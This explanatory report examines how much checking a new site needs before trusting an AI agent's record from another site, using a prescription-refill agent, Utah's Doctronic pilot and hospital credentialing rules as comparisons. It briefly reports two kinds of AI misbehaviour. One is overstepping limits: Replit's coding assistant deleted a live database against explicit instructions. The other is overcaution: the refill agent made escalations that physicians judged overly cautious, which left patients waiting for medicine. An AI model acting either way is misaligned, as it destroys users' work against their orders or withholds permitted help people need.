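# Transferring earned trust in AI agents across deployment sites

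## The decision a new site has to make

An AI agent is an AI model together with the instructions, tools, memory and permissions that let it take actions to carry out tasks. For example, an agent can renew a prescription, whereas a chatbot can answer a question about it. Hospitals, companies and city governments now use agents, and a vendor whose agent has done well at one site will naturally cite that record when offering the agent to the next. Trust transfer means requiring less checking at one site because of an agent's record at another. The new site has to decide how much less checking the record justifies, and it needs a way to find out.

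Suppose Hospital A uses an AI agent to handle medication refill requests. The agent reads the patient's chart, asks a few questions, and either approves the refill or passes the request to a clinician. It has handled 10,000 requests and made 20 serious errors, meaning approvals that a physician who had read the whole chart would have refused because of the danger to the patient. Hospital A's pharmacists checked all 10,000 decisions, so the 20 includes every serious error, even those they corrected in time. Hospital B, in another city, has a refill backlog and wants to use the agent. It must decide how many of the agent's decisions its pharmacists should check, and for how long.

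The nearest real case is in Utah. Since January 2026, residents have been able to renew about 190 medicines for $4 each through Doctronic, an AI service for which the state waived some of its rules (Nonalgorithmic, *Who renews your prescription?*, 2026). The company is talking to health systems and plans to enter other states (Managed Healthcare Executive, *Doctronic's AI for prescription renewals gets OK from Utah, stirs some debate*, 2026). Utah's experiment has also grown to include pilots with four companies, and two health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on (Bruce, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, 2026). Somebody will soon have to answer Hospital B's question about an agent with a real record.

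### What "20 errors in 10,000" measures

A site is a place where an agent is deployed, with its own users, data, tools, rules and supervision. Hospital B is a different site from Hospital A even if both buy their software from the same suppliers. An agent's track record is the log of its tasks, errors and corrections at a given site.

Reliability is the rate of specified errors under specified conditions. The agent made one serious error per 500 requests with Hospital A's patients, charts and refill rules, and that figure has no definite meaning without those conditions. The US standards agency NIST adopts the standard engineering definition in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023): an item is reliable if it performs as required, without failure, for a set period and "under given conditions". The UK Ministry of Defence's definition, reproduced in *The UK's AI Principles*, also requires regular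 re-testing, particularly when systems learn and evolve or are "deployed in new contexts".

Specifying the errors, the other half of the definition, matters as much. Hospital A's agent may also have sent several hundred patients to a clinician for no good reason. Those errors waste clinicians' time, but adding them to the 20 would produce a number that describes neither problem. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) keeps the severity of failures out of its overall reliability score because an average can hide a rare catastrophe. One of its examples is Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a live database against explicit instructions. A success rate would count that as one failed task, the same as a badly formatted answer.

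An error count also doesn't show whether the errors follow a pattern. Rabanser and colleagues gave 15 models the same tasks five times and found that agents able to solve a task often failed it on another attempt. Some models also did worse when the instructions were reworded without changing their meaning, and reliability had improved only slightly over two years of rising accuracy. Hospital B should therefore ask to see the 20 cases. If all 20 involve patients with failing kidneys, it can route those patients to a pharmacist and check the rest somewhat less closely. If the 20 have nothing in common, it needs to check much more widely, even though the error rate is the same.

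### The model, the configured agent and the workflow

"We trust this agent" can refer to three things, and the evidence for each is different.

The model is the underlying AI system, which thousands of organisations may use at the same time for unrelated purposes. Exam scores and published benchmarks are mostly evidence about models.

The configured agent is the model plus everything Hospital A added: the written instructions, the connection to the records system, and the permission to send prescriptions. Changing these can change the agent's behaviour considerably. Rabanser and colleagues ran each benchmark with only one scaffold, the software that presents tools to a model and carries out its requests, and they warn that another scaffold could give a qualitatively different reliability profile. The kind of task matters too. One agent's scores varied substantially between a customer-service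 benchmark and a benchmark of open-ended research tasks, according to Princeton's *Key Findings*, a summary of the same research.

Permissions may be the plainest example in medicine. Some drugs on Utah's list, such as levothyroxine for the thyroid, need blood tests to be used safely. Researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, quoted by Nonalgorithmic, point out that public materials do not show that Doctronic's system can see laboratory results, and add: "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." If Hospital A's agent could read laboratory results but Hospital B's records system did not expose them, Hospital B would be getting a different agent, even with the same model and product name.

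The last is the agent within one site's workflow, which includes the people who review its decisions, how quickly someone answers when it asks for help, and the patients who use it. The 20 errors in the example are the agent's own. If Hospital A had reported only the errors its pharmacists missed, the number would reflect the agent and the pharmacists together, and a Hospital B with fewer pharmacists should expect a worse one. Alon Bergman, a health-policy researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, said in a 2026 interview with Penn LDI, the university's health economics institute, that "clinical risk lives at the deployment layer." Bergman calls it nonnegotiable that health systems measure outcomes on their own patients, and cites the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely sold warning tool, as an example of what happens when they rely on the vendor's results.

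Hospital A's record is evidence about the model, its configuration and the hospital's pharmacists together, and the pharmacists stay at Hospital A. Hospital B can use the same model if the vendor supplies the same version. It can reuse only part of the configuration, because it has to connect its own records system and write its own refill rules.

### Three answers and what each mistake costs

Hospital B could count the agent's record in full and give the agent, from its first day, the freedom it had at Hospital A after 10,000 requests. This is right only if the two hospitals match in every respect that affects the agent's errors. If they do not, patients suffer the consequences. Pharmacy Times' *AI Prescription Refills Spark Debate Over Safety, Oversight, and the Future* (2026) lists reasons a routine renewal can be wrong: a change in kidney function, an added drug, side effects, or progression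 of the disease. Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs Utah's medical licensing board, told the Associated Press that "just because something was prescribed before does not mean it's appropriate now." Nonalgorithmic reports that Doctronic's data for January to September 2026 cover 2,317 requests, including 13 renewals with safety concerns in which both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI. Such mistakes do more harm at high volume. If Hospital B's agent decides 200 requests a day and a fault takes a month to find, the agent will have made 6,000 decisions by then.

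At the other extreme, Hospital B could ignore Hospital A's record and treat the agent as untested. At three minutes a review, checking 10,000 decisions would take a pharmacist 500 hours. A small hospital with 50 refill requests a week would need almost four years to build a record as long as Hospital A's, and the vendor would surely have replaced the model by then.

This delay also harms patients. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-founder, told Managed Healthcare Executive of strong interest from people who had run out of medicine and waited days for a refill. Pavelle also attributes about 30% of the harm from missed medication to difficulty renewing prescriptions, though this figure warrants some care because his company sells the remedy. The shortage of doctors is easier to document: all but five of Utah's counties lack primary care physicians in at least some areas, according to the company's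 application to the state. The agent itself can also be too cautious. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the AI declined to renew 28% of requests in the pilot's first five months, and physicians judged 31% of the escalations they reviewed "overly cautious".

The harm from trusting an agent too late gets less attention than the harm from trusting it too early. A wrong approval that puts someone in hospital leads to an investigation, but nobody files an incident report when a patient goes a week without blood pressure tablets because the refill was waiting in a queue. A hospital that looks only at its incidents will therefore probably wait too long to trust the agent.

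The remaining answer is that the record counts in part, so Hospital B can do less checking of its own but still has to do some. Some version of this has to be right in nearly every case. If the agent had made 2,000 serious errors at Hospital A, Hospital B would certainly hold them against it, so Hospital B cannot consistently treat a good record as irrelevant. But "in part" covers a very wide range. Hospital B might treat Hospital A's 10,000 requests as equivalent to 5,000 of its own, or to 50.

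Utah's handling of Doctronic offers a partial answer, although the evidence came from another task. In a study of 500 urgent-care video visits, the company's AI proposed the same leading diagnosis as the clinician in 81% of cases and a matching treatment plan in 99.2%. The study helped persuade the state to allow refills, but the agent's work is still reviewed. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), physicians check the first 250 patients' renewals before they go to the pharmacy and the next 1,000 afterwards, then a sample of 5 to 10% each month. According to JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery*, the count of 250 restarts for each class of drug, so a good record with blood pressure medicines does not reduce the review required for diabetes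 medicines.

Early results suggest the state was right to insist. Fierce Healthcare reports that the first physician to review a recommended renewal agreed with it 91% of the time, and that in 97% of cases at least one of two reviewers found it appropriate. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and agreement on a refill is a different measure from a matching treatment plan, so the gap between 99.2% and 91% doesn't measure how much performance the agent lost in the move. Still, if the state had treated the 99.2% figure as settling the matter, it would have had no reason to collect the 91% figure. The checking has also been slow. About three months in, every request still needed a licensed practitioner's authorisation, and the state wrote in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it did not yet have robust evidence of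 benefits.

Not everyone thought Utah had struck the right balance. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reports that 11 members of the medical licensing board asked the state to halt the program. The board's chair said they had learned of it from the news. Lance Downing, a physician at Stanford, told Managed Healthcare Executive that refills were not "necessarily a risky or even impressive task". This disagreement is partly about the evidence and partly about the stakes, and Hospital B would do well to debate the two separately.

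The new site can also lower the stakes by limiting what the agent does without approval at first. Rabanser and colleagues observe that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant while a person approves its output, but unacceptable once it acts alone. The agent's record at Hospital A might easily be good enough to let it draft refills for a pharmacist at Hospital B to approve, but fall well short of what Hospital B should require before letting it send them on its own.

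### Why hospitals are a useful comparison

Hospitals have long had to make this decision about people. When a surgeon moves to a new city with a licence, references and years of experience, the new hospital has to decide what to let that surgeon do at first. The licence is a state's general permission to practise, valid at many sites, but each hospital decides which specific activities a clinician may perform there, which is called privileging, and monitors new clinicians more closely at the start. So there are written rules for trust transfer, long experience of applying them, and research on how well they work, which is more than anyone yet has for agents. Some researchers want to apply this system directly to AI. Bergman and two co-authors propose that a clinical AI pass the medical licensing exams, work through a supervised period in a clinic, and only then receive a licence for a defined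 scope in that setting. Eric Bressman, a physician at the same university who also favours licensing, asks in the Penn LDI interview what it would mean "to credential these tools locally", which is the problem Hospital B faces.

The comparison with a surgeon has limits. A vendor can replace an agent's model overnight without changing the agent's name, whereas a surgeon changes more slowly. The same agent can work at hundreds of hospitals at once, with the same faults in each. A hospital can test an agent on thousands of old charts before using it with patients, which nobody can ask of a surgeon. A physician who renews the wrong medicine is a named, licensed and insured person who answers to a board, but responsibility for an automated renewal is spread across the developer, a contracted physician, a state agency, a pharmacy and the patient who accepted the terms.

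## How a hospital admits a clinician who has practised elsewhere

Suppose a surgeon who has removed 900 gallbladders at Hospital A takes a job at Hospital B in another state. Hospital B has to decide which operations she may perform and how closely to watch her. The rules for this decision come from two sources. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, sets conditions for every hospital it pays. The Joint Commission, a private non-profit that accredits most US hospitals, has more detailed standards, and Medicare accepts its accreditation as proof that a hospital meets the federal conditions.

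| Step | Who decides | Main evidence | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | State medical board | Education, examinations, disciplinary history | Before she practises in the state, then at each renewal |
| Credentialing | Hospital B's medical staff | Identity, licence, training, competence | At application; licence again at renewal and expiry |
| Data bank query | Hospital B | Malpractice payments and disciplinary reports | At application, then every two years |
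| Privileging | Governing body, on the medical staff's advice | Training, references, outside performance data if available | For each privilege she requests |
| FPPE (closer review) | Medical staff | Her work at Hospital B | After every new privilege, or when a concern arises |
| OPPE (routine review) | Medical staff | Her work at Hospital B | At least every 12 months |
| Renewal | Governing body, on the medical staff's advice | Her record at Hospital B | At least every three years |

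The Joint Commission's Accreditation 360 programme introduced a rewritten hospital manual, effective January 2026, that cut the number of requirements from 1,551 to 774 and renumbered the chapter on medical staff. *Accreditation 360* (2025), a Joint Commission webinar for hospitals, says of that chapter, "Expectations remain unchanged." Most of the guidance explaining the rules dates from 2022 or earlier and carries the old numbers, but the Joint Commission still uses it.

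### Licence, credentials and the data bank

The surgeon first needs a licence from the new state. A compact among most states speeds up the application, though each state still issues its own licence. The licence is general, so Hospital B can't use it to judge the surgeon's ability in gallbladder surgery in particular.

The next step is credentialing. Hospital B compares the surgeon with the photograph on an official identity card, then gets written confirmation of her licence, training and current competence. Whenever feasible, it must get this from the primary source, by asking the state board and the training programme directly instead of accepting her copies of their certificates. It may also pay a credentials verification organisation to do this work.

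Hospital B must also query the National Practitioner Data Bank (NPDB), a confidential federal database of malpractice payments and disciplinary actions. According to the NPDB's *Hospitals* page, hospitals are the only health care organisations that federal law requires to query it. They must do so when a clinician applies, even for temporary privileges, and every two years afterwards.

The results of Hospital B's query depend on what earlier hospitals had to report. Under the NPDB's *Reporting Adverse Clinical Privileges Actions*, a hospital must report any decision about a physician's competence or conduct that restricts her privileges for more than 30 days. It must also report a physician who gives up her privileges while under investigation, even if she didn't know about it, or in return for the hospital not investigating.

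These thresholds leave out many actions. If Hospital A doubted the surgeon's technique and required a senior colleague to be in the room for all her operations for six weeks, it would have to report that, but not if the colleague only read her charts afterwards. A 25-day suspension also goes unreported, as does a refusal of privileges because she had performed too few operations to meet a hospital's minimum. A clean result therefore means that no hospital has reported a serious formal action against her. It doesn't give Hospital B an error rate, and its reliability depends on earlier hospitals' willingness to file the reports they were required to file.

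References and outside performance data come closer to describing how she works. The Joint Commission requires recommendations from peers in her profession who know her work personally. These cover her knowledge, technical skill, judgment, communication, interpersonal skills and professionalism. Hospital B must also consider data from Hospital A's reviews of her practice, "if available". Those data are the closest thing in her file to a track record, but they are the only kind of evidence the standard explicitly allows to be missing.

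The Joint Commission's 2026 rewrite of its standards may have weakened this part slightly. Until the end of 2025, the standards required the medical staff to weigh death and complication data, and comparisons of the applicant with other practitioners, whenever these were available. The new requirement mentions neither. But the Joint Commission also moved a lot of detail from the standards into the guide its inspectors use, so hospitals may well carry on as before.

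### Requesting privileges

The surgeon now asks for privileges to remove gallbladders, repair hernias and perhaps operate on the oesophagus. For each procedure, Hospital B must work out whether it has the space, equipment, staff and money to support it. A hospital without a suitable intensive care unit might refuse the oesophageal surgery even to a surgeon who had done it superbly for ten years, because her record could not make up for what the hospital lacked.

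The surgeon also submits a statement that she has no health problems that could affect her work. The medical staff, the hospital's organised body of physicians and other practitioners, then examines her file and makes a recommendation. The governing body, usually a board of trustees, decides. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Condition of participation* (2019) makes this division of labour a federal requirement for every hospital in Medicare. To save time, the governing body may delegate straightforward cases to a committee of at least two of its voting members. An application is ineligible for this faster route if it is incomplete or if the medical staff's executive committee has recommended refusal or limits. It is usually ineligible if the applicant has lost privileges elsewhere.

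Federal law also limits how far a hospital can rely on a general qualification. The Joint Commission's *Hospital Crosswalk*, which lists the federal rules beside the 2026 standards, shows that the governing body must ensure that privileges never depend solely on certification by a specialty board or membership of a specialty society. The criteria must include the person's character, competence, training, experience and judgment.

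### FPPE, the period of closer review

Focused professional practice evaluation (FPPE) begins on the day the surgeon receives her privileges. The Joint Commission's *Focused Professional Practice Evaluation (FPPE)* describes it as a review of a practitioner who "lacks documented evidence of competently performing the requested privilege(s) at the organization". This applies to the surgeon because none of her 900 documented operations took place at Hospital B.

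The rule covers every new privilege, with "no exemption based on board certification, documented experience, or reputation". It also covers clinicians the hospital already knows. If the surgeon asks after four years to start doing robotic surgery, Hospital B must run a new FPPE for it, however well her other operations have gone. Utah's rule for each new class of drug works in much the same way.

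Hospital B designs the review itself, but it has to do so in advance and apply the design consistently. It must define:

- the criteria for evaluating performance
- how it draws up a monitoring plan for a particular privilege
- how it determines the length of the monitoring
- when someone from outside the hospital must do the monitoring.

The Joint Commission lets the hospital decide how many cases to review. A plan for the surgeon might have a colleague watch her first five gallbladder removals and read the charts of the next fifteen, looking for bile duct injuries and infections. The guidance recommends using judgment as well as counts. A count can show that she wrote a note after every operation, but someone has to read the notes to judge their quality.

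Because Hospital B sets the length of the review, the surgeon's record can still shorten it. The standards don't appear to prevent a hospital from requiring 20 reviewed cases from a newly trained surgeon and five from anyone with 500 documented operations, as long as it applies the same rule to all applicants. But Hospital B cannot reduce the number to zero.

A hospital also uses FPPE when a single incident or a trend raises a specific concern about someone who already holds privileges. The difference between the two uses matters to the next hospital because the NPDB regards a targeted review as an investigation, but not a routine review that applies to all practitioners. Hospital B would probably have nothing to report if the surgeon struggled in her first months and resigned during the routine FPPE, but it would have to report her if she resigned during an FPPE that followed a patient's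 injury.

Hospitals do not always carry out these focused professional practice evaluations (FPPEs). *Joint Commission Update 2026* (Vargas, 2026), a summary for medical staff administrators, reports that 973 of 2,076 hospital surveys in 2025 produced at least one finding against the medical staff standards. Common problems included FPPEs that hospitals had started but never finished, and generic forms that did not evaluate the privileges in question. Some hospitals had used the routine review in place of FPPE. These failures to follow the procedure do not show whether it detects incompetence when hospitals do follow it.

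### OPPE and renewal

Ongoing professional practice evaluation (OPPE) applies to all clinicians for as long as they hold privileges. Each department chooses the data, subject to the medical staff's approval. According to the Joint Commission's *Ongoing Professional Practice Evaluation (OPPE)*, the hospital may decide how often to collect data but must review them at least every 12 months. Someone with qualifications essentially equal to the clinician's should review data on the quality of an operation or a treatment decision. The reviewers may conclude that the clinician is performing well or order a focused professional practice evaluation (FPPE), and the hospital must use the results to decide whether to continue, limit or revoke each privilege.

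The choice of data is a weak point in practice. Vargas described hospitals that applied the same measures to every specialty, such as length of stay, readmissions and prompt completion of records. A radiologist has little influence over a patient's length of stay, so one who regularly misses tumours could still score well on that measure.

Privileges last at most three years, or less if the law requires. At renewal the hospital looks mainly at its own evidence. The criteria now include the surgeon's performance at Hospital B, and the hospital needs new peer recommendations only if it lacks sufficient data of its own. Hospitals must query the NPDB every two years, so one that queries only at a three-year renewal will break the law. Many therefore subscribe to a service that alerts them to new reports. The Joint Commission accepts this service once the hospital has made a first query.

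When Hospital B decides whether to let the surgeon start, it has only other people's evidence. It gathers its own from her first operation onward, and by the first renewal the 900 operations at Hospital A are largely irrelevant.

### When data from elsewhere may count

The Joint Commission's rule on using outside data in FPPE and OPPE is based on the CMS Certification Number, which the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) assigns to a certified hospital.

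Data from any location under the same number count as local, so if Hospital B has two campuses under one number, operations at either count. Data from a hospital with a separate number may only supplement local data, even when one company owns both hospitals. If a practitioner does little work at the hospital, such as a surgeon who only covers occasional nights on call, the hospital may add data from another Medicare-certified organisation where she holds the same privileges. In every case, the hospital should assess whether the outside data are relevant, recent and accurate, and it may not use them "in lieu of a process to capture local data".

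The Joint Commission announced the policy in August 2019. It recognised that in rare situations local data may be unavailable and a hospital will have to rely primarily on outside data (Mathias, 2019, *Joint Commission refines requirements for practitioner credentialing, privileging, and evaluation*). Even then, the hospital needs a process for collecting local data, because the exception applies only when there are no data to collect.

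This rule clearly states what a hospital must do, but "supplement" doesn't specify how much the outside data should count. Two hospitals could both follow the rule even if one counted the surgeon's 900 outside operations almost in full after seeing three good ones, and the other used the 900 only as background information.

The definition of "local" is also administrative. Two campuses 20 miles apart, with different nurses and operating theatres, can share a certification number, while two similar hospitals across the street may not. Inspectors can check the number easily, which is presumably largely why it is used, but it is only a rough guide to whether working conditions are the same. Federal rules do let a hospital system create a single medical staff for several separately certified hospitals, but only if the staff at each hospital vote for it and the arrangement takes account of each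 hospital's circumstances and patients.

### Temporary privileges and emergencies

The full process can take months, and patients may need the surgeon sooner. The Joint Commission's *Credentialing and Privileging* guidance allows temporary privileges on two grounds.

One reason to grant temporary privileges is that a complete application that raises no concerns is waiting for committees to meet. The hospital must already have verified the applicant's licence, training, competence and ability, and must have queried the NPDB. Anyone who has lost privileges involuntarily elsewhere is ineligible, as is anyone with a current or previously successful challenge to their licence. These privileges last no more than 120 days. They are fairly well justified, because the hospital already has most of the evidence and would learn little more by waiting for a board meeting.

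The other, more common ground is an important patient care need. A patient may require a skill that nobody at the hospital has, or the only specialist may be away. Under the Joint Commission's standards, the medical staff must then verify only current licence and current competence, in addition to the NPDB query that federal law requires. The hospital's bylaws set the time limit. The need must be real, and the hospital must document it. In the guidance's example, a hospital that would lose one of its three anaesthetists because of a late renewal, and so face a backlog of surgery, probably qualifies, while one that would lose one of eleven paediatricians probably does not.

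In both cases the chief executive grants the privileges on the recommendation of the medical staff president, and the hospital remains responsible for the quality of care, as a legal summary on JD Supra notes. FPPE starts as soon as the privileges are granted, so a surgeon who receives temporary privileges on 1 July starts FPPE that day, even if the governing body doesn't meet until 15 September. Urgency can shorten the review of her past work, but it doesn't delay the observation of her current work. That seems right, because a hospital needs to watch a newcomer more closely when it knows less about her.

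The timetable is more flexible still in emergencies. Hospital bylaws must describe a separate process for disaster privileges. The Joint Commission's *Emergency Management* guidance for outpatient facilities also lets privileges that expire during a declared national emergency continue automatically, if the facility has activated its emergency plan and state law permits. The facility then has 60 days after the emergency ends to complete the overdue reviews. This concession is modest because it benefits clinicians the facility has already observed.

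### Credentialing by proxy

Telemedicine is the main case in which one hospital may adopt another's judgment of clinicians. For example, a small rural hospital might pay a distant hospital to read its X-rays at night, and 40 radiologists may share the work. The rural hospital would otherwise have to verify and assess all 40, and it might not employ a radiologist who could judge them.

Since 2011, Medicare's rules have allowed it to rely on the distant hospital's credentialing and privileging decisions instead. People in the field call this credentialing by proxy. The conditions are in section 482.22 of title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The two hospitals need a written agreement, which must ensure that:

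- the distant hospital participates in Medicare
- each radiologist holds privileges there, and the distant hospital supplies a current list of them
- each radiologist has a licence that the patients' state has issued or recognises
- the patients' hospital reviews the radiologists' work internally and sends the results back.

The information it sends back must include at least every adverse event that results from the service and every complaint about the radiologist. The distant hospital uses this information in its periodic appraisals. A hospital may make a similar agreement with a telemedicine company that is not a hospital if the company's process meets the same federal standards. A parallel rule in the online federal regulations (eCFR) covers critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly rural.

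Under the proxy arrangement, the rural hospital's governing body still grants the privileges, and the hospital may choose to do the full process itself. The Joint Commission's 2026 standard on the subject, MS.20.01.01, keeps the option and the duty to send information back.

This arrangement is easier to defend than a general right to rely on another hospital's decision, for two reasons. First, the radiologist reads the rural hospital's images at her usual desk, with her usual software and colleagues, so more of the conditions behind her record still hold than would for a surgeon in an unfamiliar operating theatre. Second, the rural hospital must report back, which at least partly addresses the change in patients and scanners because the distant hospital learns of harm it could not otherwise see. If 30 hospitals use the same radiologist and each reports its adverse events, the distant hospital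 can notice a pattern that would look like bad luck at any one of them.

The minimum still doesn't give the hospital an error rate, because a list of adverse events and complaints doesn't include the number of images she read correctly. The list also leaves out any mistake that nobody noticed.

### How England differs

In England, a surgeon who wants to operate in a private hospital needs practising privileges, which are permission from its management to practise there. Many of these surgeons are self-employed at the private hospital and have their main job in the National Health Service. The law does not require anything like FPPE for each new privilege, so the private hospital has more freedom to rely on a surgeon's record elsewhere.

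A British medical licence carries more information than an American one. The General Medical Council licenses doctors for the whole of the United Kingdom and normally requires them to revalidate every five years. A senior doctor, called a responsible officer, makes a recommendation about each doctor's revalidation, drawing on annual appraisals that should cover all of the doctor's work, private and public. An American state board usually renews a licence when the doctor pays a fee and proves she has continued her education, and it leaves each hospital to review the operations a surgeon performs there.

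## Whether a clinician's performance carries over from one hospital to another

The Joint Commission assumes in its rules that a surgeon's 900 operations at Hospital A do not settle how well she will operate at Hospital B. If her results depended only on her own skill, most of the local checking would be unnecessary, since Hospital B could confirm that her results were genuine and let her start. Her record would be of little use outside Hospital A if her results depended mainly on the nurses, anaesthetists and intensive care there.

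Most tests of whether a clinician's performance carries over between hospitals have studied coronary bypass surgery, in which the surgeon uses a vein or artery from elsewhere in the body to carry blood past a blockage near the heart. This operation suits such tests because a few percent of patients die, several states record those deaths along with how ill each patient was before surgery, and many American heart surgeons operate at more than one hospital.

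### The same surgeon at two hospitals

Comparing a surgeon's results before and after a change of job is hard to interpret, because she is also more experienced afterwards. Huckman and Pisano (2003), in *The Effect of Organizational Context on Individual Performance*, avoided this problem by studying surgeons who worked at more than one hospital in the same few months. Their data cover every bypass patient in Pennsylvania in 1994 and 1995, with more than 38,000 operations by 203 surgeons at 43 hospitals. In an average quarter, about 30% of the surgeons operated at two or more hospitals.

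They modelled each patient's chance of dying in hospital, accounting for the patient's age and illnesses and for the recent death rates of the surgeon and the hospital. The model also included the number of bypasses the surgeon had done in the previous quarter at this hospital and the number she had done at all others. If each bypass improved her later work equally, regardless of where she did it, the two counts should have had about the same effect on the patient's chance of dying.

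When a surgeon did about 18 more operations a quarter at the same hospital (one standard deviation), a patient's chance of death there was 0.34 percentage points lower, almost a fifth of the 1.8% average. An increase of one standard deviation at other hospitals, which was 10 operations, was associated with a fall of 0.01 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The pattern held when Huckman and Pisano controlled for each hospital's fixed characteristics.

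The estimates imply that an operation at another hospital had about 6% of the benefit of one at the same hospital. That figure is very imprecise, because the margin of error for outside operations includes both nearly the full benefit of local ones and a harm about four-fifths as large. But the two effects differed significantly from each other, so practice is unlikely to carry over in full. These data can't show whether it carries over a little or not at all.

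Huckman and Pisano calculated that moving every such surgeon's patients to her main hospital would have prevented fairly few deaths in Pennsylvania, about 12 a year out of 598. For a surgeon who split her cases 60/40 between two hospitals, the patients' death rate would have fallen from 3.00% to 2.68%.

Hospital B wants to know whether a surgeon's good results at one hospital predict good results at another. The research measured where practice improves results, which is a different question. A surgeon could gain nothing at Hospital B from last month's cases at Hospital A and still be better than her colleagues at both.

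*Single- Versus Multicenter Surgeons' Risk-Adjusted Coronary Artery Bypass Graft Procedural Outcomes* (Shroyer, Gioia and colleagues, 2018) addresses that question more directly. It used national registry data on 543,403 non-emergency, first-time bypasses from 2011 to 2014, and identified 668 surgeons who worked at two hospitals. Deaths among these surgeons' patients were 1% above the number expected from the patients' condition at the home hospital, where the surgeon did most of her operations, and 17% above it at the satellite hospital. The risk-adjusted death rate was therefore about 16% higher at the satellite hospital for the same surgeons.

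Some of that gap may come from the satellite hospitals being worse for everyone who operated there, rather than from unfamiliarity. Either way, a satellite hospital that expected the surgeon's death rate to match the rate at their home hospital would have been too optimistic.

### Familiarity and influence

Huckman and Pisano suggest familiarity as one of two reasons why a surgeon might do better where she works most. Most heart surgeons in their data were independent contractors, whereas the anaesthetists, nurses and technicians usually worked for one hospital. A team that knows its surgeon can operate with very little talking, and a surgeon who comes every week knows the equipment and the routines.

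The other possible explanation is influence. Bypass surgery earns hospitals a lot of money, so a surgeon who brings in many patients may be able to insist on the best anaesthetist and nurses. To separate influence from familiarity, Huckman and Pisano added each surgeon's share of the hospital's bypass cases to the model as a rough measure of influence. Local volume still mattered, and they concluded that familiarity plays a part. The evidence for this step is weaker, though, because the difference between local and outside cases was no longer significant at conventional levels with influence in the model, and they had no record of who was in the operating theatre.

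If familiarity is the cause, Hospital B can build it quickly by giving the new surgeon the same team every week. If influence is the cause, she will get the second-best team until she has enough patients to demand a better one, unless the hospital assigns staff on some other basis.

The type of experience also seems to matter. Kc and Staats (2012), in *Accumulating a Portfolio of Experience*, followed 71 surgeons for ten years after the introduction of a bypass technique performed on a beating heart, without the usual heart-lung machine. Experience with the new technique helped more than experience with conventional bypass, but it was also more specific to the hospital where the surgeon gained it. Operations at other hospitals even slowed a surgeon's learning at the current one. This is likely because every heart team already knows the conventional operation but has to learn a new one along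 with the surgeon. If so, the most relevant part of a surgeon's record may also be the part that carries over least to a new hospital.

### Other explanations

Because surgeons and patients do not end up at hospitals at random, a surgeon's death rates could differ between hospitals even if she performed identically at each. One surgeon in Huckman and Pisano's data had a death rate of 0.7% at one hospital and 6.8% at another. The published rates imply that patients at the second hospital had nearly twice the expected risk of death. Adjusting for this cut the second rate to 3.6%, still five times the first. But the adjustment can only use what the hospital recorded. If the surgeon took her frailest patients to one hospital and the records did not capture how frail they were, that hospital would look worse than it was.

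Case mix can explain almost all of a gap in patient outcomes. Penn LDI's *National Comparison of Operative Outcomes of New and Experienced Surgeons* describes a comparison of surgeons within the same hospitals. New surgeons' patients fared worse, but the type of operation and whether it was an emergency explained nearly all of the difference. Shroyer and colleagues excluded emergencies, so their result is more convincing on this point.

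The same surgeon's rates are also based on very few deaths, one in 143 operations at the first hospital and five in 74 at the second. Huckman and Pisano chose her as an example because the contrast was so stark. Pooling 203 surgeons makes the average effect much more reliable than any single surgeon's figures, but a hospital judging one applicant has only that applicant's figures.

Cardiologists may send patients to the hospital where a surgeon already does well, in which case her high volume there is a result of her performance rather than its cause. Huckman and Pisano used the previous quarter's volume to guard against this. That helps if her results changed only recently, but not if she has done better at one hospital for years and her referrals reflect it.

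A study of new surgeons in Florida gives some reason to doubt that volume has any effect. Huesch (2009), in *Learning by doing, scale effects, or neither?*, followed 57 newly trained heart surgeons and their 19,978 bypass patients from 1998 to 2006. The study compared each surgeon with herself over time, which removes any lasting difference in ability between busy surgeons and less busy ones. Neither the surgeon's current volume nor her accumulated experience had a significant effect on deaths. Huesch also found no persuasive evidence that patients had gone to the better surgeons.

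Huesch also estimated that almost all the value of past experience disappears from one quarter to the next. That estimate means little if the benefit of experience is too small to detect, though on its own it would fit well with the Pennsylvania study, where the previous quarter's cases mattered. The two studies conflict on whether volume matters, and the difference may come from the method or from the inexperience of the Florida surgeons. Neither supports treating a large number of past operations as a credential in itself, and the outcomes of those operations are separate evidence.

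Some comparisons even favour surgeons who work at several hospitals. *Longitudinal trends in 30-day mortality* (2023), a study of national Medicare data for 2011 to 2016, found a 30-day death rate of 2.24% for these surgeons and 2.50% for those who worked at one hospital, though the difference had disappeared by 2016. Bryan and colleagues' analysis of Medicare data, summarised in Becker's ASC's *Multisite surgeons have higher 30-day readmissions than single-site surgeons, study says*, found a slightly higher readmission rate for multisite surgeons, at 8.78% against 8.66%. These figures compare different surgeons, and hospitals presumably invite the good ones. A surgeon can be better than average and still do worse at her second hospital than at her first, so comparing the same surgeon's results across hospitals is more useful for Hospital B.

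### Which surgeons depend on the hospital

An average loss from changing hospitals could hide large differences between surgeons. Mourot (2024), in *Should Top Surgeons Practice at Top Hospitals?*, examined these differences using Medicare records of 111,059 bypass patients, 2,911 surgeons and 1,167 hospitals from 2011 to 2017. Mourot grouped surgeons and hospitals by their patients' risk-adjusted survival and estimated how well each group of surgeons did at each group of hospitals. To correct for sicker patients choosing particular hospitals, Mourot used patients' distance to each hospital, which affects where they go but should not affect how sick they are.

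Surgeons with high survival rates did well at almost any hospital, but those with low survival rates did much better at good hospitals. Mourot's explanation is that the best surgeons cause fewer complications, while the best hospitals are good at rescuing patients who have them. A surgeon whose patients rarely bleed or develop infections seldom needs the hospital to rescue them.

The better surgeons tended to work at the better hospitals, where by this account they were needed least. Mourot estimated that moving the weaker surgeons to the stronger hospitals could cut deaths within 30 days of surgery by 20%. The estimate leaves out how patients and hospitals would react to the moves, so it is more useful as a measure of how much the pairing of surgeons and hospitals matters than as a forecast.

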